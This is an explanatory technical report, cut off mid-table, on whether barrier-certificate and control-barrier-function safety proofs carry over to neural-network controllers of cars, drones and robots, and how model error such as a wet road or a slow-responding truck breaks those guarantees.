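# Do barrier-certificate safety proofs carry over to AI-controlled physical systems?

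## What does a barrier certificate prove?

A barrier certificate is a mathematical proof that a system described by given equations never enters a set of unsafe states. The method comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines, and researchers have applied versions of it to cars, drones, walking robots and teams of robots. A certificate covers every starting point in a region, for all later times, whereas a test drive shows only what a car did once from one starting point. But the proof is about the equations, and a machine may not move as they predict. This mismatch matters more now that neural networks control machines. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) point out in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that learned controllers do impressively well on hard robotics problems but lack safety guarantees.

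Control engineers call the physical system, such as a car, a drone or a power grid, the plant. The state is the list of numbers that describe the plant at a moment. For a car heading straight at a wall, distance and speed are enough. The policy is the controller, which maps observations to commands, such as how hard to brake. It can be anything from a one-line formula to a large neural network. Nobody has exact equations for a real plant, so the proof uses a nominal model, which is a set of equations giving the rate of change of the state for each state and command. Putting a fixed policy into those equations produces a closed system, in which the state alone determines how the state changes.

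Dawson and colleagues define a closed system as safe if no trajectory that starts in a given set of initial states ever enters the unsafe set. This is a modest property, since a car that never leaves the garage has it. A barrier certificate proves only safety, meaning that bad things do not happen. It does not prove what computer scientists call liveness, meaning that good things eventually happen.

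### The theorem and its proof

Let h be a function that assigns a number to every state. The safe set consists of the states where h is zero or more, and h must be negative at every unsafe state. This report always uses h ≥ 0 for safe states, though some authors, including Dawson and colleagues, use the opposite sign. The aim is to prove that the safe set is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

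The nominal model gives the velocity of the state, and the chain rule then gives the rate of change of h: multiply the gradient of h by that velocity. An engineer can therefore compute dh/dt at any state without solving the equations of motion, which is usually hopeless for a complicated machine. Now suppose that the system starts with h(0) ≥ 0, and that for some constant α > 0 the inequality

dh/dt ≥ −αh

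holds at every state. Then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) at every later time t, so h never becomes negative and the system never reaches an unsafe state. The proof is short.

1. Define y(t) = e^(αt) h(t).
2. By the product rule, dy/dt = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh).
3. The inequality makes the bracket zero or more, so y never decreases.
4. Hence e^(αt) h(t) ≥ h(0). Dividing by e^(αt) gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), which is zero or more because h(0) is.

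If someone spends at most a tenth of their bank balance each day, the balance can keep falling but never drops below zero. The inequality limits h in the same way, letting it fall only at a rate that shrinks as h shrinks. Kong, He and colleagues (2013) proved the same bound in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* by solving a differential equation for their version of h. They call the inequality the exponential condition.

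The idea goes back to the 1940s, when Mitio Nagumo showed that only the edge of the safe set needs checking. If h is not decreasing at any state where h = 0, no trajectory can leave the set. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) turned this kind of reasoning into a method for checking engineered systems, including hybrid ones, which mix smooth motion with sudden switches. The method also allows for disturbances, outside influences such as wind that the controller does not choose. The condition on dh/dt must hold for every disturbance in a set fixed in advance, so a single function h covers the worst case. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) also treats random disturbances, for which it gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the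 unsafe set.

Prajna and Jadbabaie gave two conditions for a closed system. One, like Nagumo's, restricts dh/dt only at the edge. The other forbids h from decreasing anywhere. The second is much more demanding, but it turns the search for h into a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve efficiently. The exponential condition lets h fall inside the safe set and, once α is fixed, still keeps the search convex. In a worked example in *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (2018), the relaxed condition certified a much bigger safe region than forbidding every decrease did.

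The edge-only condition can hold even when a system crosses from safe to unsafe. Suppose a point with position x moves right at constant speed 1, and h = −x³, so that negative positions are safe and positive ones are not. The gradient of h is zero at the edge, x = 0, so dh/dt = 0 there and the condition holds, yet the point still crosses. Requiring the gradient of h to be nonzero everywhere on the edge fixes this. Prajna and Jadbabaie's edge-only theorem does not include this requirement. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) does, and notes that an earlier paper by some of the same researchers left it out. Imposing the inequality dh/dt ≥ −αh at every state also avoids the problem, because for h = −x³ the inequality fails just before the point reaches zero.

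Finding a suitable h is usually harder than using it, as Prajna and Jadbabaie acknowledge. They offer a method for systems whose equations are polynomials. It restricts h to polynomials too, so that each condition becomes a claim that some polynomial is never negative. Checking such a claim is intractable in general (NP-hard), so they check the stronger condition that the polynomial is a sum of squares, which a standard optimisation technique can do in reasonable time. A successful search for h completes the proof, but the system may be safe even if the search fails, because a polynomial can be non-negative without being a sum of squares.

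### From checking a controller to correcting one

A barrier certificate applies to one closed-loop system, which includes the policy. If engineers retrain the policy, they need a new proof. A control barrier function avoids this because it doesn't assume a particular policy for choosing commands.

Suppose the nominal model has the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u is the command. Here f describes how the plant drifts by itself and g describes what the command adds. A great many machines fit this form. The chain rule now gives

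dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u,

where ∇h is the gradient of h. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region of interest, at least one command that the plant can deliver satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh. The inequality thus sorts the commands at each state into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Any policy that always picks an acceptable command keeps the system in the safe set, provided that its commands do not change too abruptly from one state to the next. No new argument is necessary, since with such a policy in place the system is closed and satisfies the theorem.

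Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer proposed the first definition of a control barrier function in 2007. It required a command that stops h from falling at all. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) relaxed this to the form above, but with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero allowed in place of αh. The linear form αh remains common, and the safety filters in the 2026 dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* use it. The general condition is also necessary under mild assumptions. If a safe set is closed and bounded, the gradient of h is nonzero on the set's boundary, and some controller keeps the system inside, then h is a control barrier function on that set.

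From here it is a small step to the safety filter, a program that sits between policy and plant. At each moment the filter takes the policy's command, π(x), and solves this optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ½‖u − π(x)‖²
subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x), with u among the commands the plant can deliver.

If π(x) already satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest command that does. Finding that command is easy because the command enters the inequality linearly, so the computer only has to minimise a quadratic function under linear constraints. According to Ames and colleagues, programs of this type have run between 200 and 1,000 times a second on robots and scale-model cars.

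The optimisation problem doesn't depend on how the policy works internally, so the proof is the same whether the policy is a neural network that nobody understands or a person with a joystick. However, *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025) makes the guarantee conditional on h being a valid control barrier function. Otherwise, the optimisation problem may have no solution at some state, which leaves the filter with no safe command to send. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) adds that the theorem applies only if the filter overrides the policy every time the policy's command breaks the inequality.

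### A car and a wall

Consider a car at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v. The command u is the braking deceleration, and the brakes can deliver at most a = 8 m/s². A negative u means the car accelerates. In the nominal model, d falls at rate v and v falls at rate u.

Setting h = d does not work, even though a crash means that d reaches zero. The rate of change of d is −v, which does not contain the command, so at any given instant the brakes make no difference to the inequality. A car one metre from the wall at 20 m/s would count as safe, although no brakes could stop it in time. Ames and colleagues, in their 2019 overview, describe this lack of direct control as normal in robotics, where commands act on acceleration and most constraints are about position.

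A better function subtracts the distance the car needs in order to stop. At full braking that distance is v²/(2a), so let

h = d − v²/(2a).

This is how far from the wall, in metres, the car would stop if it braked as hard as it could from now on. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 400/16 = 25 m, so the edge of the safe set lies 25 m from the wall, and it lies further back at higher speeds. *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) uses the same idea to build its barriers, and the 2019 overview gives a general method that produces the same result. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, follows it forward from each state in the nominal model, and sets h to the smallest clearance along the way. If the manoeuvre is full braking, the clearance is smallest where the car stops, so h = d − v²/(2a).

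Differentiating h gives

dh/dt = −v + (v/a)u = −v(1 − u/a).

Under full braking, u = a, the rate is zero and h stays constant. So at every state in the safe set the car has at least one command that satisfies the inequality, and h is a control barrier function there. Writing out −v(1 − u/a) ≥ −αh and solving for u, for a moving car, gives the filter's rule:

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

At 20 m/s and 35 m from the wall, h = 10 m. With α = 1 per second the rule requires braking of at least 8 × (1 − 10/20) = 4 m/s², half of what the brakes can do. If the policy already brakes at 5 m/s², the filter leaves it alone. If the policy is coasting, or speeding up, the filter brakes at 4. The constant α governs how early the filter steps in, as these values for a car at 20 m/s show:

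| Distance to the wall | h | Least braking, α = 0.5 | Least braking, α = 1 | Least braking, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | 4 m/s² | none | none |
| 35 m | 10 m | 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | none |
| 30 m | 5 m | 7 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

A large α lets the car brake later and harder, while a small α makes it brake earlier and more gently. In the nominal model, the car is safe with any positive α. As α goes to zero, the condition becomes the old rule that h must never decrease, which requires full braking at any distance, even a kilometre from the wall. The exponential condition avoids this by limiting how fast h can decrease instead of forbidding any decrease.

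Suppose the policy never brakes and lets the car coast towards the wall, starting 35 m away at 20 m/s, with α = 1. The filter then brakes exactly as much as the rule requires, and h stays equal to the bound in the theorem, falling from 10 m at the start to about 3.7 m after one second and 0.5 m after three. The car keeps slowing as it approaches the wall and never reaches it.

If the car were outside the safe set, the same inequality would make h rise back towards zero. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage when noise or modelling errors push a system out of the safe set. This car cannot use it, because when h is below zero the inequality requires braking at more than 8 m/s², which is the most the brakes can deliver.

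So h has to include the braking limit from the start. The 2016 paper shows why in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed unless slower traffic is ahead. The controlled car starts 150 m behind a slower one. The first barrier requires a gap of at least 1.8 seconds' travel but ignores braking limits. With it, the car keeps its distance but exceeds the range of acceleration that its designers consider comfortable. The paper then derives barriers from the stopping behaviour of both cars, with braking capped at a quarter of gravitational acceleration. With these, the car brakes earlier and stays within both the gap and braking limits throughout. The paper's barrier for lane keeping is almost the same as the one for the wall: the room left before the edge of the lane, minus the square of the sideways speed divided by twice the maximum sideways acceleration.

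### What the proof takes for granted

Nothing can go wrong in the ideal car because the example assumes that the theorem's six premises all hold, but each of them can fail.

1. The equations are right. Every value of dh/dt comes from the nominal model, and the plant has to move as the model predicts.
2. Disturbances stay within their bound. The proof covers every disturbance in the set that the engineers fixed beforehand, and none outside it. (For the car and the wall that set is empty.)
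3. The filter has the true state. It computes h from the actual distance and speed, and Dawson and colleagues likewise set out the basic theory for a state that the controller can observe in full.
4. The plant carries out commands in full and on time. Ames and colleagues derive their stopping distances on the supposition that there are no reaction delays. For systems with delay, Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Methods for Safety Verification of Time-Delay Systems*, had to extend the certificate itself.
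5. The system starts in the safe set. Step 4 of the proof uses h(0) ≥ 0.
6. The unsafe set captures the harm. The theorem keeps the car off the wall, and a pedestrian who does not appear in the definition of h has no protection from it.

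## Can a certificate cover a controller that was learned?

To certify a closed system, an engineer must show that dh/dt ≥ −αh at every state, and dh/dt depends on the command the policy sends in that state. If the policy is a one-line braking formula, the engineer can substitute it into the inequality and do the algebra. A neural network is also a formula, but it contains thousands to billions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from reading them how hard the car will brake at 20 m/s.

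If the nominal model is exact and the controller always has the true state, only the learned policy is in doubt. Engineers can then calculate bounds on the network's commands and use them in the proof, train the network together with its certificate, or leave the network as it is and put a safety filter after it.

### Analysing the network and the plant together

Take the car from before, with h = d − v²/16 and α = 1, and let a network choose the braking from the distance and the speed. The exponential condition holds if the network brakes at 8(1 − h/v) m/s² or more at every state in the safe set. There are infinitely many such states, so testing them one at a time cannot settle the question. The analysis works with boxes of states instead:

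1. Pick a box, for instance all distances from 34 to 36 m combined with all speeds from 19 to 21 m/s.
2. Work out the hardest braking that the condition demands anywhere in the box. In this box it is about 5.5 m/s², at the corner where the car is fastest and closest to the wall.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the network's output over the whole box.
4. If the bound is at least as high as the demand, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise cut the box into smaller ones and go back to step 2.
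5. Continue until the boxes that pass cover the safe set.

The simplest way to do step 3 is to calculate a range for each neuron's output, one layer at a time. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function such as max(0, z), so a range for each input gives a range for the output. These ranges always contain the true output, but they can be much wider than necessary. Suppose two neurons always output the same number, between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always 0, but the calculation gives a range of −1 to 1 because it doesn't use the fact that the two numbers are equal.

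Smaller boxes give tighter ranges, but more of them are needed. Cutting each axis into 100 pieces makes 10,000 boxes for the car, which has two state variables, and 10¹⁸ for a drone with nine. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) list more sophisticated methods, including ones based on constraint solving and optimisation, but note that verifying neural networks is NP-hard in general.

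All this assumes that an h is already available. Without one, an analyst can start with the box of initial states, bound the network's commands there, compute a box containing every state the plant could reach a moment later, and repeat. Each new box includes the overestimate from the previous one. According to Zhao and colleagues, the error may explode, and this method usually establishes safety only up to a finite time. A barrier certificate has no such time limit.

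Both kinds of analysis apply to one particular set of weights, so any further training voids them.

### Training the policy and the certificate together

An ordinarily trained network may be unsafe, in which case no analysis can prove it safe, or it may be safe but very hard to verify. Zhao and colleagues therefore train two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the certificate h. They require h ≥ 0 at every initial state, h < 0 at every unsafe state, and dh/dt > 0 wherever h = 0. Because the last inequality is strict, it rules out the earlier counterexample, h = −x³.

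The training needs no simulated driving. It goes like this:

1. Lay a grid of sample points over the state space. For a car that has to follow a straight path, the grid has 65,536 points.
2. Add up penalties for violated conditions: max(0, ε₁ − h) at each initial point, max(0, ε₂ + h) at each unsafe point, and max(0, ε₃ − dh/dt) at each point where h is close to zero. The small numbers ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are safety margins.
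3. Adjust the weights of both networks until the total penalty is zero. The policy's command appears in dh/dt, so the last penalty trains the policy as well as h.
4. Give both networks to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, and ask it for a state that violates one of the conditions. If the solver shows that no such state exists, h is a barrier certificate.
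5. If the check fails, increase the margins and train again.

Step 4 is necessary because the penalties cover only the sample points, and a neural-network certificate proves nothing until someone has checked its conditions at every state. The first pair of networks for the car, trained with ε₃ = 0, failed the check, and a pair trained with ε₃ = 0.01 passed.

Zhao and colleagues obtained verified controllers for five systems: the car, an inverted pendulum, an oscillator, a bicycle that has to stay upright, and an artificial example. The policy networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of five neurons. On a laptop, the solver took between 5 and 15 seconds for each of the three systems with two state variables. For the two systems with three state variables, it took 22 minutes for the bicycle and 101 minutes for the artificial example. Five systems are too few to fit a growth curve, but the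 trend is discouraging for verifying a humanoid robot this way.

The verified car also drove rather badly at first. It stayed within the permitted 5 units of the path, as the certificate guaranteed, but settled far from the path. The researchers had to add further penalties to make it follow the path closely.

Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) train one certificate for a whole range of plants in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*. The form of the equations is known, but some parameters are not, such as the mass of a drone that carries different loads. The certificate is a function V that stays below a threshold c at safe states and exceeds it at unsafe ones, so c − V serves as h. V must also shrink towards zero as the system approaches a goal, so a valid V proves that the system reaches the goal as well as that it stays safe.

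For a plant with known parameters, some command at every state must make dV/dt ≤ −λV, where λ is a positive constant. When the parameters are uncertain, a single command at each state must satisfy this inequality for every possible plant. Checking the extreme cases is enough because, for a fixed state and command, dV/dt varies linearly with the uncertain parameter, so its value for any intermediate plant lies between its values at the two extremes. For the drone, this parameter is one divided by the mass. If the heaviest possible drone weighs 1.5 times as much as the lightest, two inequalities cover every mass in between. With several uncertain parameters, the same reasoning applies to the corners of their range.

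All the results are from simulations with randomly varied parameters. The controller kept every run safe in four tasks: a drone with nine state variables hovering above the ground, a second drone affected by the air cushion near the ground, a Segway ducking under an obstacle, and a satellite approaching another. The comparison method, robust model predictive control, plans several steps ahead each time it chooses a command. It was also safe on both drones, but kept at most 21% of runs safe on the Segway and 39% on the satellite. It needed more than 170 milliseconds per command, while the certificate-based controller needed less than 20. The comparison somewhat favors the certificate-based controller, because model predictive control had to use linear approximations of the equations.

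The method did worse with a drone flying among obstacles in a vertical plane, which reached the goal without a collision in 83% of runs. A valid certificate should have ruled out both collisions and failures to arrive. But Dawson and colleagues say they did not verify their 2021 certificates exhaustively, and on fine grids they found small violations in parts of the state space. They argue that a theorem about "almost Lyapunov functions" makes such violations tolerable, although in their appendix they say only that the theorem may extend to certificates of this kind. They also concede that good performance in simulation is no substitute for rigorous verification. I agree, and I read the 83% as a sign that the method finds good controllers but does not yet prove that they will avoid collisions and reach the goal.

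### Putting a filter after the network

With the filter, the proof doesn't require understanding the network. The filter is built so that, for every state in the safe set and every command the network might send, the command it passes on satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh. By the theorem, the plant therefore stays in the safe set whatever the network's weights are.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove the corresponding result for systems that move in time steps. They consider reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. If the system starts in the safe set and the filter only lets through commands that keep it there for one more step, then it stays there for all steps. This covers every policy that appears during training, including the random one at the start. It would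 equally cover a policy written by a saboteur, or a vision-language-action policy, which is a huge network that turns camera images and instructions into robot commands. With an exact model, even a policy that searches for gaps in the filter finds none. (If the model is wrong, it might.)

One technical detail deserves attention. The continuous-time theorem assumes that commands do not jump about too wildly, whereas a digital controller holds each command for a short time Δt and then switches. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, calculate the effect for the simplest possible plant, a point whose command is its velocity. Under mild conditions, after k steps

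h ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(0) − μ/(αΔt),

where μ is the largest error that comes from treating h as a straight line over one step. So h may dip slightly below zero. The dip shrinks to nothing as the steps get shorter, because μ falls faster than Δt does.

Finding h is still hard. Oh and colleagues point out that computing the largest possible safe set on a grid does not scale beyond six state variables. For larger systems, engineers need a clever formula or a learned h, and a learned h raises the verification problem again. But they only have to find h once, however often they retrain the policy.

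| Route | What engineers must know | What voids the proof | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse network and plant together | The nominal model and every weight of the network | Any retraining | Badly with the size of the network and the number of state variables |
| Train policy and certificate together | The nominal model and both networks | Retraining either network; with a filter at run time, only retraining the certificate | Training has coped with nine state variables; a full check took 101 minutes for one system with three |
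| Put a filter after the network | The nominal model, the command limits and a valid h, but nothing about the network | A state with no acceptable command, or a command that bypasses the filter | Independent of the network's size; finding h gets harder with each state variable |

### When the filter has no good command

A designer can easily choose an h that leaves the filter with no acceptable command in some states. Suppose the designer wants the car to stay at least two seconds from the wall and sets h = d − 2v. Then dh/dt = −v + 2u, and at the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the inequality requires u ≥ v/2. At 20 m/s that means braking at 10 m/s², but the brakes can only deliver 8. The filter's optimisation problem therefore has no solution, even though the car is 40 m from the wall and could stop in 25. At speeds above 16 m/s, h is not a control barrier function for this car, despite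 seeming cautious.

Two constraints can also conflict even when each can be met on its own. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the earlier rule with α = 1 requires braking of at least 6 m/s². If a lorry is following closely, a second barrier might allow at most 4 m/s², and then no command would satisfy both. Similarly, Dawson and colleagues mention that controllers combining a safety barrier with a separate goal-seeking condition tend to get stuck when no command meets both, which is one reason for merging the two into a single V.

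A common remedy is to let the optimiser violate the inequality for a large penalty, so that it always returns a command. Dawson and colleagues do this in several of their simulations, though not for the nine-variable drone. The least bad command is probably better than none, but the theorem no longer applies when that command violates the inequality. The only clean solution is to build the limits into h, as the stopping-distance barrier does, and to check all the constraints jointly.

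Even if an acceptable command always exists, the plant may never complete its task. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction has to reach a charger directly behind a long wall, and its policy always steers straight toward the charger. Near the wall, the filter removes only the part of the command that points into the wall, so the robot slides sideways until it is exactly opposite the charger. There the whole command points into the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stays put until its battery runs out. If someone nudges it to one side, it slides back to the same spot. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only safety.

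Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that adding a filter to a controller that worked well without one can create resting points of this sort, endless loops, and trajectories that run off to infinity. They adjust the controller and parts of the filter together, using simulated trajectories to see where the system ends up. In numerical obstacle-avoidance experiments, the method can remove the traps while keeping the system in the safe set. However, it covers only linear systems with linear controllers, and it loses some of the convenience of designing the filter separately from the policy.

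### Training with the filter switched on

A neural policy can learn to account for the filter if the filter is active during training. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the filter was added only after training. Because the policy had not learned to account for the filter, it kept issuing unsafe commands and the filter kept overriding them, which made the system oscillate.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that, if the filter is present during training, the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward should learn from the command the filter passed on. Otherwise it attributes the results to commands that the plant never carried out.

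Oh and colleagues prove that a filter can restrict what a policy tries without lowering the best reward that a safe policy can earn. They define a perfect filter as one that blocks a command only if the command would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available and earns the same reward. Conversely, a safe policy could have done anything that a policy does behind the filter. The best achievable reward is therefore the same for filtered policies as for safe ones, and an algorithm that finds the optimum with the filter on has found the best safe behaviour, provided that the same filter stays on afterwards.

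Barrier filters are generally not perfect in this sense. With α = 0.5, the car's filter requires braking at 4 m/s² when the wall is still 45 m away, although the car could safely coast longer. A policy trained with the filter in place can learn to adapt to this restriction, but it may earn less reward.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters without barrier functions on a simulated wheeled robot. One filter used a learned network to classify states as safe or unsafe. The other simulated the robot taking the proposed command and then following a fallback policy, and allowed the command only if the simulated robot came to a safe stop. Over two tasks and five training runs for each, the simulating filter had no safety violations. The learned filter had some, because of errors in the network, but fewer than two standard methods without a filter. Final rewards with either filter matched or exceeded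 those of the unfiltered methods.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the argument to contests. In their game, two four-legged robots on a small field each try to reach the other's end line, and a robot immediately loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained the filter against an opponent trying to make the robot fail, then kept it on while the policies learned to play. In simulation, these policies had a higher win rate than those trained with eight other safe-learning methods. The theorem behind the approach assumes perfect filters for both players, but the experiments used a learned approximation, so the result is evidence about how well the robots play and doesn't certify their safety.

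Yang and colleagues provide the clearest numbers on switching a filter on and off. A simulated point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Some policies trained behind a barrier filter, some received a penalty in their reward for unsafe commands, and some had both or neither. The penalty was

min(∇h·u + αh, 0) + exp(−‖u − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where u is the policy's proposal, u_safe is the filter's correction and σ sets the scale. The first term measures how badly the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and the rest grows more negative as the correction gets larger. These are the success rates over 1,000 random test environments:

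| Training | With the filter at run time | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the filter alone did very well with the filter on, but once the researchers removed it, the policy did worse than an ordinary one trained without a filter. Presumably it had learned to rely on the corrections. Adding the penalty taught the policy to propose safer commands itself. The researchers didn't run the ordinary policy with a filter added afterwards, so the experiment doesn't test the reports of oscillation.

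Yang and colleagues want to remove the filter after training, because running it on a humanoid robot takes computing power and noise in the estimated state makes its corrections less reliable. They trained a humanoid with the filter and the penalty, and it then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. This is useful for training a policy that behaves well, but the barrier proof applied only to the filtered system. In the simpler navigation task, the unfiltered policy still failed in 73 of 1,000 environments.

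## What happens when the machine differs from its model?

Suppose the braking car is now on a wet road. In the nominal model, its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s², but the tyres now lose grip above 5 m/s². The car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 25 m from the wall, exactly on the edge of the safe set, and the filter commands full braking. Stopping at 5 m/s² takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. After 25 m, the square of the speed is still 20² − 2 × 5 × 25 = 150, so the car hits the wall at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h.

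The proof correctly shows that a car that obeys the nominal model never reaches the wall, but this car doesn't obey that model. At the edge of the safe set, the filter calculates dh/dt = −v(1 − u/a) = 0, because it takes both u and a to be 8. The car actually slows at 5 m/s², so h falls at 20 × (1 − 5/8) = 7.5 m/s. Once h is below zero, the filter can only keep commanding braking that the car can't achieve on this road.

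The filter can even let the car crash when immediate braking would have prevented it. If the car starts braking 45 m from the wall, as hard as the wet road allows, it stops with 5 m to spare. But with α = 1 the filter requires no braking at 45 m, because h is still 20 m. Suppose the policy coasts, so the car brakes only as much as the filter requires. After about 1.2 seconds, the filter requires more than the 5 m/s² the wet road allows. By then the car is 23 m from the wall at 16 m/s and needs 27 m to stop, so it crashes at about 6 m/s.

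A designer who expects rain can assume braking of 5 m/s² instead of 8, which gives h = d − v²/10. The car is then safe on both wet and dry roads, but at 20 m/s the edge of its safe set is 40 m from the wall even in dry weather. Covering ice that permits only 1 m/s² moves the edge back to 200 m, a margin few drivers would accept. Much of the research on robust barriers tries to protect against model error without shrinking the safe set this much.

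### Errors with a known bound

Small errors can do much less damage than the wet road, and for simple plants a short calculation gives the exact amount. Consider a warehouse robot that must stay on one side of a painted line. Its distance from the line is x, its command u is a velocity, and slipping wheels add an unknown velocity d of at most δ in either direction:

dx/dt = u + d, with |d| ≤ δ.

The barrier is h = x, and the filter's rule is u ≥ −αx, which doesn't allow for d at all.

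1. In the worst case the slip points towards the line, so dx/dt ≥ −αx − δ.
2. Define y = x + δ/α. Then −αx − δ = −αy, and so dy/dt ≥ −αy.
3. This is the inequality of the original theorem with y in place of h. If y starts at zero or more, it stays there.
4. Hence x never falls below −δ/α.

With α = 2 per second and δ = 0.1 m/s, the robot crosses the line by at most 5 cm. This bound is tight because the robot does end up 5 cm over the line if the policy always drives at it as fast as the filter allows and the slip always pushes in the same direction.

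Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, call this property input-to-state safety. A safe set has it if the set is contained in a forward invariant set, with a margin between them that grows with the largest disturbance and is zero when there is none. They prove that the property holds if the disturbance lowers the bound on dh/dt by at most ι, an amount that grows with the size of the disturbance. With the linear form of the condition, h then never falls below −ι/α. Engineers already left buffers around their safe sets but, according to Kolathaya and Ames, could not estimate how big the buffers should be. In earlier work on lane keeping, small sensing errors had carried vehicles over the limits of narrow lanes, and in work on flying robots, delays had caused collisions.

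The argument works only if the inequality holds outside the safe set as well as inside it. If the condition applies only at the boundary, as Nagumo's does, a disturbance of any size can push the plant out of the set, and the condition does not require it to return.

A controller that is safe without a disturbance can also fail completely with one. In an example from Kolathaya and Ames, the plant is dx/dt = −x + x²u and has to stay at or below x = 2. The command u = 0 achieves this, because any positive x then decays. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command, the rate of change at x = 2 is −2 + 4 = 2, so x rises, faster as it grows, and doesn't stay within any larger set either. If the controller instead sends u = −x², completing a square shows that x stays below 2 + δ²/4, where δ is the maximum size of the disturbance. For a disturbance of 1, that bound is 2.25. The disturbance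 is multiplied by x², so the controller has to counteract it most strongly where the plant responds most to commands.

If even 5 cm is too much, the engineer can tighten the rule by the worst-case error. For the robot this gives u ≥ −αx + δ. Its true velocity is then at least −αx whatever the slip does, so the original theorem applies and the robot never crosses the line. In general the filter enforces

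∇h·f + ∇h·g u ≥ −αh + (the most by which the error can lower dh/dt).

This reduces the space the robot can use. It can't get closer than 5 cm to the line when its wheels don't slip, or closer than 10 cm when they slip steadily away from the line.

The same repair fails for the car. If the wet road is treated as a disturbance that removes 3 m/s² of braking, the tightened rule is u ≥ 8(1 − αh/v) + 3, which requires 11 m/s² at the edge of the safe set. Even on a dry road, the brakes deliver only 8 m/s². The warehouse robot can always back away from the line a little faster, but the car at the edge is already braking as hard as it can. That is also why the wet-road crash is so much worse than a 5 cm overstep. A barrier can absorb a disturbance only if the designer has kept some of the actuator's range in reserve. Setting a = 6 in the formula for h, for example, would leave this car 2 m/s² of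 braking for slopes, gusts and worn brake pads.

### A truck that braked late

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, applied these ideas to a class-8 truck, the heaviest class of American road lorry, without a trailer. The truck had to keep a minimum gap behind another vehicle. The barrier h was the actual gap minus the required gap, which was 21.5 m when both vehicles drove at 16 m/s and 2 m when both stood still. A person steered while the controller handled the engine and brakes. The researchers recorded the leading vehicle's hard braking once and streamed the recording to the truck in every run, so that differences between runs came from the truck alone.

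In simulation, an ordinary cruise controller violated the required gap, but the same controller with a barrier filter did not. On the real truck, both consistently violated it. The nominal model assumed the truck would accelerate or slow exactly as commanded, but the engine and brakes responded late, and actual acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². When the researchers added the recorded difference to their simulation, the filter failed there too.

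They decided against modelling the brakes in detail. Instead they treated the difference as a disturbance with δ = 4.5 m/s² and tightened the barrier condition to

dh/dt ≥ −αh + ‖b‖²/ε,

where dh/dt comes from the nominal model, b = ∇h·g is the effect of the command on h, and ε is a positive number. The disturbance can lower dh/dt by at most ‖b‖δ. Completing a square gives ‖b‖²/ε − ‖b‖δ ≥ −εδ²/4, so the true rate of change satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh − εδ²/4. By the same steps as for the warehouse robot, h never falls below −εδ²/(4α). Since δ doesn't appear in the filter, the engineer can choose ε without knowing the disturbance, and the guarantee weakens gradually if the disturbance turns out to be larger than expected.

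With a constant ε, the extra caution is much the same whether the truck is near the limit or has plenty of room. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) lets ε depend on h. Alan and colleagues use ε = ε₀e^(λh), which makes the added term large close to the edge and small further inside. The guaranteed minimum is then the value of h that equals −ε(h)δ²/(4α). They tried nine settings with three runs each:

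| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed minimum of h | Lowest h measured | Extra following distance at 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 3 | 0 | −151.9 m | 3.0 m | 6.2 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 m | −0.5 m | 3.5 m |
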